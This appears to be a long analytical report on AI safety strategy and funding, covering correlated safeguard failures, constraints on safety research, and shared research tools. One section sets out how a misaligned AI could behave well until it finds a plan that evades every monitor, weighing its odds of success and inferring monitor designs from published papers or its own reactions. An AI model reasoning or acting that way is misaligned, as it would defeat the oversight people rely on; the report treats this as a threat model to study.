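The interviewed experts disagreed about whether future models will reason entirely in their internal states, without writing out their steps. If they do, all the safeguards that depend on reading those steps will fail together. Developers could refuse to build such models, but the models they build instead might be less capable or more expensive.

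### Competitive pressure

Competition can weaken every safeguard at once. A company in a hurry may shorten its tests, review fewer alarms and give more staff access to the model's weights. Suppose five independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time at a careful company and 20% of the time at a rushed one. The chance that all five fail rises from 1 in 100,000 to 32 in 100,000. Halving the failure rate of one safeguard would only halve that chance.

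In Dung and Mai's table, developers' unwillingness to accept a safety tax (the extra burden of making a system safe) is clearly a failure mode for only two methods. Methods with a low safety tax avoid this problem because companies already use them, and human feedback also makes products more helpful. But the table records whether developers would adopt a method, not how carefully they would apply it. A company using human feedback might collect too few ratings or skip checking what the model learned from them.

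Evidence that competition is weakening all kinds of safeguards is mostly indirect. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. This is evidence of speed rather than of competition's effects, since a company without rivals could also move too fast. Companies can also resist competitive pressure, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model.

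Dung and Mai conclude that political action to make developers more willing and able to bear safety taxes is crucial. A rule that kept the company in the example careful would cut the joint risk by a factor of 32, far more than most single safeguards could once the others are in place. This is a better argument for funding governance alongside technical work than the claim that governance is one more layer of defense.

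### A system that defeats every layer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would lose a conflict with a far more capable machine, even though nobody can predict how. Similarly, one can predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves.

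Applied to layered safeguards, the objection runs like this:

1. Most attacks fail because they happen to get past some layers and not others. A very capable misaligned system would search for a single plan that gets past them all.
2. It could behave well until it found one.
3. In the meantime it would look like a safe system, and failed attempts by weaker systems wouldn't reveal the holes it was going to use.
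4. If the plan worked, people would have no chance to repair the safeguards and try again.

On this view capability is a common cause, and above some level a sixth layer is as useless as the other five.

Dung and Mai think extreme capability could defeat four of the seven methods they consider. The exceptions are not very reassuring. Amplification is an exception because the human role in it limits what the system can learn to do. They expect representation engineering to work on systems of any ability because it acts on the parts of the network that drive behaviour. That assumes those parts stay readable, and researchers have already trained smaller models to detect steering.

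A common reply is that the system wouldn't know enough about the defences to plan around them. It might not know which monitors read its output, what triggers them, or whether an apparent opportunity is a trap. Suppose the system values success at V, getting caught at −L, and doing nothing at zero. It expects to gain by trying only if its chance of success is above L/(V + L), which is 50% when V and L are equal. In that case, if it expects to get past each of five independent layers with probability 0.8, its overall chance is 33%, so it holds back even though it could probably beat any one layer. At 0.95 per layer, its overall chance is 77%, so it tries.

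Developers partly control how much the system knows, and they reveal a lot. They publish the designs of their safeguards, which may end up in later models' training data, and they use their models to help write tests. Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use, so traps will fool them less often. Agents can pool what they learn, as when an agent in the DeepMind swarm found a flaw in the proof checker and stored the discovery for future runs. If the monitor is a similar model, a system could use its own reactions to estimate the monitor's.

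Deterrence also depends on the system having something to lose. If a system expects its developer to replace it next month, it loses little by getting caught, so L is small and even a poor chance of success may be worth taking. A system that can wait may try later, when it knows more.

That last point also weakens the objection, because a system of middling ability can't be sure that its successor will share its goals, so waiting is risky. If capability grows in steps, some misaligned systems should make their attempts too early and get caught, which would give people a warning and examples to study. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if capability jumps past this stage, or if developers see the warnings and carry on. Attempts by today's models still often fail, as they did in Anthropic's hidden-task tests.

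Experiments can't show what a vastly superhuman system would do, but researchers can measure how much it helps now to keep the details of monitors secret from a model. They could give an attacking model a full description of the monitors in half of the trials and no description in the rest, then repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the difference in success rates shrinks because uninformed attackers succeed more often, the argument for relying on secrecy is getting weaker.

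Someone who accepts the objection has good reason to prefer capability restraint to another monitor. A system that is never built can't evade safeguards, and restraint tends to fail for political reasons, unlike the monitors. Someone who gives more weight to the reply should look for monitors whose workings a model can't learn from published papers or infer from its own reactions. This is a reason to keep some designs secret, even from outsiders who want to check them.

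## Competing claims about what limits AI safety today

When two efforts are strong complements, the next dollar is often best spent entirely on one of them. Suppose a company's monitors raise 100 genuine alarms a week, and its one reviewer can read 20 of them. Adding a monitor that raised 50 more would not increase the number of alarms read, while adding a second reviewer would double it. Reviewers are the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits the result. The shortage would end with five reviewers, who could read every alarm, and a sixth would have nothing to do until the monitors improved.

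The harm from ignoring a shortage depends on how easily one agenda can replace the other. Say two equally weighted agendas have $40 million and $10 million, and a funder has another $30 million. Unless the agendas are perfect substitutes, the funder does best by giving the whole sum to the smaller one, which makes them equal. The table shows how far other allocations fall short of the best result.

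| Elasticity of substitution | Even split of the $30m | All $30m in the larger agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 17% |
| 1 (multiplicative) | 7% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 56% |
| 0 (no replacement possible) | 38% | 75% |

A funder who isn't sure which agenda is scarcer can hedge by splitting the money. Under the multiplicative rule, concentrating the money on one agenda is better only if the funder is at least 78% sure of picking the scarcer one. When neither agenda can replace the other, being more than 50% sure is enough.

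### Recognising a binding constraint

Nearly every team wants more staff, money and computing power, so a complaint about a shortage is weak evidence that the shortage is limiting progress. An input is more likely to be limiting progress if a little more of it would change the result a lot, if other inputs go unused for lack of it, and if results improve once the shortage eases.

Each of these signs can mislead. High pay for senior researchers may reflect how much companies will spend on faster models rather than how much another researcher would add to safety. A safety method may sit unused because developers lack the time to adopt it, or because it doesn't work. Improvement after a shortage is relieved is the most reliable sign, but it may be brief because another input soon becomes scarce.

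Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considered how people reallocate their time to examine whether non-coding work strictly limits research at Anthropic. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If every result needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only let researchers do twice as much of the other work, so they would need twice as much code rather than eight times as much.

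The bottleneck could be looser. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, the eightfold rise would imply that AI had made coding about 114 times faster and that researchers now spent 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. An elasticity of 0.5 would imply that coding was 23 times faster and took 17% of their time, and Kwa treats 0.5 as roughly the lower limit. Others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions, one of which is that the extra code is worth writing. A commenter on Kwa's post described a workplace that now tests product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before.

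A funder could apply the same check to a safety agenda. If AI makes interpretability experiments easier to run, and researchers respond by spending less of their time on them and more on deciding which results to trust, then judgement has become the scarcer input.

### Seven candidates

People concerned with AI safety point to at least seven constraints on the field. Each claim implies that easing the constraint would bring a particular gain, and that something else is being wasted in the meantime.

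| Claimed constraint | Gain to expect from relieving it | What should be idle now |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Testers can trust a clean result | Tests whose results nobody can interpret |
| Measurement | Boards and regulators can set and enforce limits | Officials who would act if they had a clear reading |
| Time and political will | Developers use methods and heed warnings that already exist | Findings that developers ignore |
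| Senior researchers and managers | Junior staff produce much more | Able juniors without supervisors, and unspent grants |
| Computing power and model access | Outsiders can study the strongest models | Experiments that outsiders have designed but can't run |
| Funding | Good teams grow quickly | Capable people whom funders turn away |
| Security | Companies can share access or wait without fear of theft | Outside evaluators whom companies keep out for fear of leaks |

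### Interpretability and measurement

Amodei argued for interpretability in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Anthropic has a large interpretability team, so Amodei was also arguing for something his company does well.

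This claim got a partial test in 2026, when the autoencoders that put activations into words helped Anthropic audit Opus 4.6. Relieving part of the shortage was therefore useful, but it didn't make testers fully confident when an audit found no problems. The tools may still be too weak, or testers may also lack something else.

Amodei's emphasis has since changed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Amodei's first concern in September 2026 was that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, and that he called on the industry to slow down. This is compatible with his earlier position if interpretability researchers mainly need more time.

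The evidence for a shortage of measurement comes largely from METR. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, a set of tests quickly becomes outdated. If its hardest tasks take eight times as long as the current horizon, the horizon will reach them after three doublings, or less than 11 months.

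Results become fragile before that. As models neared the limit of its earlier tasks, METR found in March 2026 that correcting one statistical mistake lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Alignment tests have the additional problem that recent models can increasingly tell them from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake, according to Girit, Hariharan and Shor in METR's *Notes*.

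Surveying people doesn't easily solve this problem. In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

An imprecise measurement can be good enough for some decisions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On that estimate, a company that had promised to act at 1.3 would know it had reached its threshold, because the whole interval is above 1.3. If it had promised to act at 2, it could not tell. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible.

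If poor measurement is the main limit on AI safety, better measurements should change what companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If companies carry on as before after such findings, the main limit is their willingness to act. METR has a stake in this question because its work is measurement. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but received free use of the company's models.

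### Time and political will

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think humanity mainly lacks time. As Carlsmith understands their strategy, it starts with a global pause and then relies on enhanced human labour. This means work by people whose abilities have been greatly improved by technology, for example by copying a brain into a computer. MIRI doesn't sell AI models, but it has staked its reputation on AI safety being very hard.

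The Decoder also quotes Anthropic, an AI company, as saying it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research could keep up. A company that fears falling behind if it slows down alone has a commercial reason to want its rivals to slow down too.

Carlsmith argues that time still matters even if AI systems do most of the alignment work, because they also need enough time before the next generation arrives. Carlsmith also doubts that AI labour would help much with a global pause if the main obstacle is political will. The employees who signed the July letter, however, thought the technical tools for pacing were missing, so political will alone might not be enough.

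Countries that seem unwilling to slow AI development may not trust their rivals to slow down too. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your country would certainly win by rushing, and only extinction counts, it should hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival will too.

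Leaders need more trust in the rival if they care who is in charge afterwards. If they value a surviving world led by the rival half as much as one they lead themselves, and a shared one three quarters as much, they need to be 63% confident in the rival's restraint. A reliable way to detect cheating could give them that confidence. So someone who believes that safety mainly needs time may still have good reason to fund measurement first.

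### People, money, access and security

Carlsmith calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow", and METR's recent work is consistent with a shortage of people. Its assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, on a question that many governments would like answered. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late or not at all because of its limited capacity. METR's successful fundraising suggests that people are harder to find than money, although it takes time to hire and train staff with new money.

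Vacancies are weaker evidence, because any growing organisation has them. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), for example, advertises openings across research, design and product at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Employers may attract more applicants by describing a shortage of talent, and funders can explain unspent money by saying good projects are rare. To show that managers are the constraint, a funder would need to find that juniors with good supervision produce far more than equally able juniors without it.

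Money may be scarce in some parts of the field and plentiful in others. A small group that studies whether companies are capturing their regulators is unlikely to receive any of the money that Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on evaluation. Grant applicants tend to see funding as the problem. Their claim is more credible if groups that win a first grant soon produce work that others use, and less credible if the money goes unspent while they look for staff.

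Computing power seems less likely to limit safety work inside the leading companies than outside them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports Anthropic's argument that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share of computing power given to safety is a poor measure of the effort devoted to it. The argument is reasonable, but a company that gives safety a small share has an interest in making it. A useful test would be to offer the company's safety teams twice as much computing power and see how soon they used it.

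Outside researchers are worse off because the strongest models are often unreleased. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that even METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. More access would help only so much, though, since METR struggled to interpret the private evidence it did see.

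The case for security is that theft of model weights can undo other safety work, for instance by erasing the lead that lets a cautious company wait. *Securing AI Model Weights* called for much more investment over several years to keep out the most capable attackers. This argument benefits companies, because it justifies secrecy, and security agencies, because it justifies larger budgets. A company whose weights are secure may still release a dangerous model, so stronger security helps most where the owner is already careful.

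### When AI does more of the research

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its AI research and development its own models perform. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way to inform the public while the world considers slowing down. In August, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from under 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

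According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages in July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude was therefore assessing its own importance, using records chosen by the company that sells it. The rise is too large to dismiss for that reason, but 26% is a rough figure.

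As AI speeds up research, the tasks it speeds up least become the constraint. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 50 spent running experiments, 30 checking the results and 20 choosing the question. If AI cuts the experiments to 5 hours, the project takes 55 hours, and checking takes more than half of them. If AI then halves the checking time, the project takes 40 hours, half of them spent choosing the question.

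The capacity to check AI agents' work already seems scarce. METR found in March that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. People who rely on such tests will accept a lot of poor work unless they also read the code. At Anthropic, automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. The others may be trivial, but staff couldn't read them all in any case.

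AI models' judgement about what to work on is improving, from a lower base. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic said that same month that its speed-up was concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they could "not yet" automate the organisation.

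Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, METR's staff considered none of them useful. This may be the most telling result for safety. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model most easily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and much safety work has no such answers.

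That difference could make time scarcer. If AI doubles the pace of capability research but speeds up safety research by only 30%, each year brings what used to take two years of capability research and 1.3 years of safety research. Safety research would then move faster than it did without AI labour but fall further behind capability research.

### Computing power and Google's contrary report

Computing power may be the next limit on AI research as a whole. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a feedback loop in which AI finds better algorithms, which in turn improve AI. In their model, human labour, data and several uses of computing power can each become a bottleneck if they strongly complement AI's abilities. They roughly calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks,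 must raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived, and that this gain has grown recently.

Google DeepMind's experience is consistent with a bottleneck outside coding. In October 2026, the company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. METR, by contrast, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

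The companies may differ. *My picture of the present in AI* describes Google's models as substantially worse at coding and at acting as agents, and suggests a smaller speed-up there. It also estimates that engineering is generally 1.6 times faster, but overall progress only about 1.15 times faster. Those figures imply that a 1% gain in engineering speed adds about 0.3% to progress, an effect so small that Google could easily miss it in its own trend.

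Some of the acceleration elsewhere may also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. A better training method can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

But Google's own account has shifted. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes a late November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. AI could be a major factor without changing the long-run trend if it only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The shift may also reflect the different occasions, since a company has reason to sound steady when it reports on risk and fast when it promotes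 new models.

Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This is evidence that computing power is not a hard limit there, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The best evidence about which input is scarce inside a leading lab is therefore not public.

### Whose constraint

Some of these claims conflict less than they seem to, because the people making them lack different things. A leading lab has models, money and computing power, but lacks trustworthy checks and the freedom to wait while rivals advance. A government has the authority to make everyone wait, but few people who can test a model. A university group may have good ideas but no access to the models that matter. A small donor can't buy political will or a data centre, but might pay for one experienced manager.

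A disagreement is real if the two sides would still disagree after trading positions. If a government gave MIRI's leaders and Amodei the same power over AI development, MIRI's leaders would halt it everywhere, while Amodei would require tests and waiting periods. They differ over how hard alignment is and how fast research can solve it, and neither question depends on who controls the budget. By contrast, a lab that wants better monitors and a university group that wants access could agree completely about what the field needs and still spend their next dollar differently.

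Donors also have to consider how long a grant takes to work. Training a senior researcher may take five years, while Claude's share of leading roles at Anthropic went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. A grant that takes years to work should fund the input that will be scarce when the work is finished. That input is most likely to be checking and judgement, because AI has so far helped least with them, but this could change within one grant cycle if a model learned to design good evaluations.

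## Shared research infrastructure as a hedge between agendas

A funder who can't tell which agenda or input will matter most can pay for infrastructure that many agendas use, such as software, data, open models, computing power and programmes that train researchers.

### When shared tools beat a single bet

Suppose only one of four agendas will turn out to matter, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a grant to the right agenda is worth 1 and a grant to any other is worth nothing, the best single grant has an expected value of 0.4. Spending the same money on shared infrastructure would be better if it were worth 0.5 whichever agenda matters. If it were worth less than 0.4, the funder should back the most likely agenda instead.

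The threshold is always the probability of the most likely agenda. A funder who is 70% sure of one agenda should buy infrastructure only if it yields more than 0.7, while a funder who considers all four equally likely should buy it if it yields more than 0.25.

One way to estimate the yield is to count the time a tool saves. If $1 million pays for five researcher-years in any agenda, a $1 million tool has to save more than two researcher-years in whichever agenda matters. If it saves each team three months of one person's work, more than eight teams in that agenda have to use it.

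The test assumes that others are funding the agendas. Tools complement research, so they are worth nothing for an agenda nobody is working on. If the two least likely agendas have no other funders, the infrastructure is worth only 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.35, and the single bet is worth more.

### Testing frameworks and access to model internals

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a free toolkit for writing, running and scoring tests of AI models. By June 2026, according to AISI, more than 240 people had contributed code to it, and a companion library, Inspect Evals, offered over 200 ready-made tests. METR built its own evaluation platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research replaced its in-house framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, citing features that would have taken it months to build. AISI chose these testimonials, but Apollo's switch is still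 some evidence that Inspect is useful, since teams rarely abandon their own software without good reason.

Neuronpedia is a website where interpretability researchers can browse, search and steer the internal features of about 40 open models. Johnny Lin started it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of one small model. Its listed supporters include Anthropic and several philanthropic funders, and it hosts work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and many academic groups.

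A site like this can spread a new method quickly. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the code for their autoencoders, which put activations into words, along with trained versions for popular open models. Ten days later, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) described a free service that let any researcher request up to 120 such explanations an hour.

Larger experiments need more hardware than most universities have. Running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a way for researchers to share that hardware:

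1. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, for instance an instruction to set three neurons to a fixed value.
2. NNsight, a free software library, turns the code into a graph of operations to add to the model.
3. The library sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), whose machines already have the model loaded.
4. Those machines run the model with the added operations and return the results that the researcher asked to save.

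Many researchers can use one loaded copy of a model at the same time. Researchers seem to need this kind of access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that score below 40% on a standard knowledge test, even after much better open models had come out. They suspect that engineering barriers are the cause, though some researchers may prefer small models because they are easier to understand.

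The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for NDIF. HigherGov, which tracks federal awards, lists the amount committed as $6.2 million, up from $1.6 million. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* counts more than 110 papers that used NNsight or NDIF. Anyone can run NNsight on their own machines, but the free hardware is open only to researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

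### Open models, computing power and training

Many companies publish a model's weights but not how they made it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, also releases the training data, code and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) of its Olmo models. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate apparent progress. Outsiders would struggle to study this effect without the training data.

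The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another American nonprofit, gives safety researchers free access to a cluster of 256 A100 chips. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* lists dozens of papers that used the cluster, including one whose method automatically bypassed GPT-4's safeguards. In 2025, CAIS accepted new outside users only if they had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences.

Training programmes produce people, who can change agendas more easily than software can. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a 2025 grant of £845,790 to ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in alignment. MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, also trains some participants to make grants. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes how these participants interview experts, assess proposals and pitch neglected work to possible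 grantees.

### One study that used several of these

Feng and colleagues, a team of five at the University of Tokyo, used interpretability methods to study an evaluation problem, the link between evaluation awareness and refusal. They relied on other people's work at nearly every step.

| Resource | What the team used it for | How easily it could have done without |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, an open-weight model | Main experiments | Easily, by using another open model |
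| Three checkpoints of Olmo 3 | Comparing one model after successive training stages | Hardly, since most developers don't release them |
| NNsight | Recording activations | With more programming |
| Inspect Evals | Scoring refusals on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks | With more programming |

The team could probably have replaced Inspect Evals, since it wrote its own scoring prompt for another benchmark. But without the Olmo checkpoints, it could hardly have discovered that remarks about tests became much more common after the final stage of training.

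Counts of users and papers don't show whether a tool made research possible or only made it faster. A popular tool may save a thousand people an afternoon each, while a less popular one makes a few important studies possible. Funders should ask a tool's recent users what they would have done without it.

### Why common tools are underfunded

As with costly safety methods, no single user may gain enough to pay for a shared tool. Six organisations that would each save $300,000 by using a $1 million tool would gain by buying it together, but none will buy it alone. Charging for the tool would put off small users, who often cost almost nothing to serve. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) states that the site has no plans to make money. It therefore depends on grants, as does most of this infrastructure.

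Maintenance also earns little credit. Researchers can publish a paper about a new method, but usually not about keeping an old one working on new models. AISI describes much of the work that supports evaluations as "invisible, rarely documented", and says every team that attempts serious evaluation develops it from scratch. In June 2026 it published a guide to its own methods and systems so that others would not have to.

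Sharing software takes time too. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, reported putting most major changes on hold for two months to clean up and document the code. The small team's engineering capacity had limited Neuronpedia's collaborations with researchers.

Another difficulty is that no single agenda owns these tools. A foundation's interpretability and evaluation programmes might both benefit from NNsight, and each might reasonably expect the other to fund it. Few people are in a position to notice if neither does. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that most of the money philanthropists hope to spend on AI safety is waiting on a tiny number of advisers. The post is a recruitment notice for grantmakers, so its writer has a reason to stress the shortage.

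### What governments and foundations have paid for

In 2025, NSF and the chipmaker Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years, the largest recent investment in open models. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Nvidia contributed $77 million of this, and the first new computers came online in May 2026. The award is meant to help science in general, so safety researchers benefit mostly as a side effect.

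Britain's main contribution besides Inspect is the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Most of this paid for particular projects, but the UK government also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. According to AISI, there were more than 800 applications, so about one in thirteen succeeded. Despite this demand, AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

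Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has mostly made larger bets on particular teams. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes its largest AI safety grant yet, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. The foundation also urges its grantees to consider larger computing budgets. This helps those grantees, but outsiders benefit only if they can use the computers too.

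Large awards don't guarantee that infrastructure will last. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in 2026 to pursue research on very large models. Ai2's board chair told GeekWire that it's "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board has to weigh whether trying to keep pace is the best use of philanthropic money. The NSF and Nvidia project continues, but if open models fall further behind the leading ones, safety researchers who experiment on them will learn less about the systems that worry them most.

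### Bias towards current language models

All of this infrastructure favors some agendas over others. Every model on Neuronpedia and every model NDIF advertises is a language model, and Inspect tests systems that already exist. A theorist who wants to derive safety properties from first principles gets little from any of these tools, and a lawyer drafting a liability rule benefits only indirectly, through better measurements.

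Suppose the four agendas in the test, with their probabilities of being correct, are interpretability (0.4), evaluations (0.3), governance (0.2) and theory (0.1). A package of tools that yields half the value of a correct bet in the first two, a tenth in governance and nothing in theory is worth 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.37. A direct grant to interpretability is worth more, at 0.40, even though the tools yield half the value in the two most likely agendas.

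The tools also depend on the assumption that future systems will resemble current ones, which Krakovna identified in an early post on portfolios as one to hedge. If it is wrong, most of the tools will lose value together. A funder who supports them as a hedge should therefore also make some direct grants to theory and governance. Training programmes can be more neutral, though ARENA's focus on engineering gives it the same bias as the tools.

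### Help for capabilities

Open infrastructure can also help developers build more capable systems. Ai2's recent Olmo Hybrid design matches earlier models with much less training data and is about twice as efficient in some cases. Ai2 estimates that up to 82% of a training effort can go into exploration rather than the final model. It publishes that work so that other labs needn't repeat it, which also helps labs with little interest in safety.

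Skills spread in the same way. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* reports that researchers with deep expertise in efficient open models moved to Microsoft, which is trying to build its own advanced AI.

The infrastructure test can subtract the harm from speeding up dangerous capabilities. If infrastructure yields 0.5 but this harm offsets 0.12, its net value is 0.38, which is less than that of the best single bet. Some direct grants do similar harm, which the funder should subtract as well.

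The risk varies a lot between tools. Neuronpedia probably helps a leading company's capability teams very little, since such companies have their own tools for studying models. A published recipe for more efficient training is more of a concern. CAIS's rule for its own work, set out in *AI Safety Research*, is not to pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. A funder could apply a similar rule to open models by paying for checkpoints and documentation of existing training methods, but not for the search for more efficient ones.

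### When everyone uses the same tool

AISI, METR and Apollo now all build evaluations on the Inspect framework. If all three found a model safe, a regulator might treat the results as independent confirmations, but a flaw in the shared code could have skewed all three results. When Apollo retired its own framework, it saved months of work but removed a possible check on Inspect.

This kind of error has happened elsewhere. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) audited work on a benchmark for identifying molecules. Teams had reused each other's components without examining them, and undocumented default settings inflated the reported performance of later methods. But the audit also found that small differences in how teams calculated scores could by themselves reorder the rankings. Giving up shared tools would therefore replace inherited errors with inconsistent scoring.

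Interpretability tools are particularly exposed to one another's errors because they are built on one another. According to Neuronpedia, circuit-tracer, which maps the steps in a model's computation, can run on NNsight, and Neuronpedia itself uses circuit-tracer. An error in NNsight could therefore affect people who have never heard of NNsight.

Standardising the analysis doesn't solve this. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined how much findings about a model's circuits depend on which defensible choices the analyst makes. It measured a "flip rate" of 0.73, and fixing the most influential choice removed only 0.14 of that. A popular tool that fixed every choice by default would make results agree far more often without making them more likely to be right.

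### Second implementations and their cost

The most direct remedy is to have another team write the same tool independently and compare the outputs. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes interp-engine, new software for reading and steering activations. Neuronpedia checked it against other engines on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix several incorrect outputs in those engines. Neuronpedia wanted the software mainly for its speed, so the check took little extra work. Funders can sometimes get a second implementation cheaply by supporting a rival tool that is useful for other reasons.

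A second implementation built only as a check is harder to justify. Suppose 100 studies costing $200,000 each rely on a tool every year, with a 5% chance each year that a hidden flaw spoils them all. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so a second implementation that would catch 60% of such flaws in time is worth up to $600,000 a year. If only ten studies use the tool, the second implementation is worth at most $60,000 a year, which would barely pay for a part-time programmer.

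AI is making such checks easier. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) has AI agents re-implement published social-science analyses and trace any differences in results back to the code. However, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which also used AI for its recalculations, acknowledges that a second program can rule out an arithmetic slip but not a mistake that both programs share. Pairing a program written by a person with one written by a model is probably safer, as it usually was for the programming-contest problems.

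Re-examination also depends on what the original researchers release. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) could re-examine two groups' interpretability results because both had published their materials, and it notes that most work of this kind is released without them. Funders could make such releases a condition of their grants and pay for the extra weeks of work. For tools that regulators or several evaluators rely on, funders could also pay one team to keep a small set of tests running on separate software.
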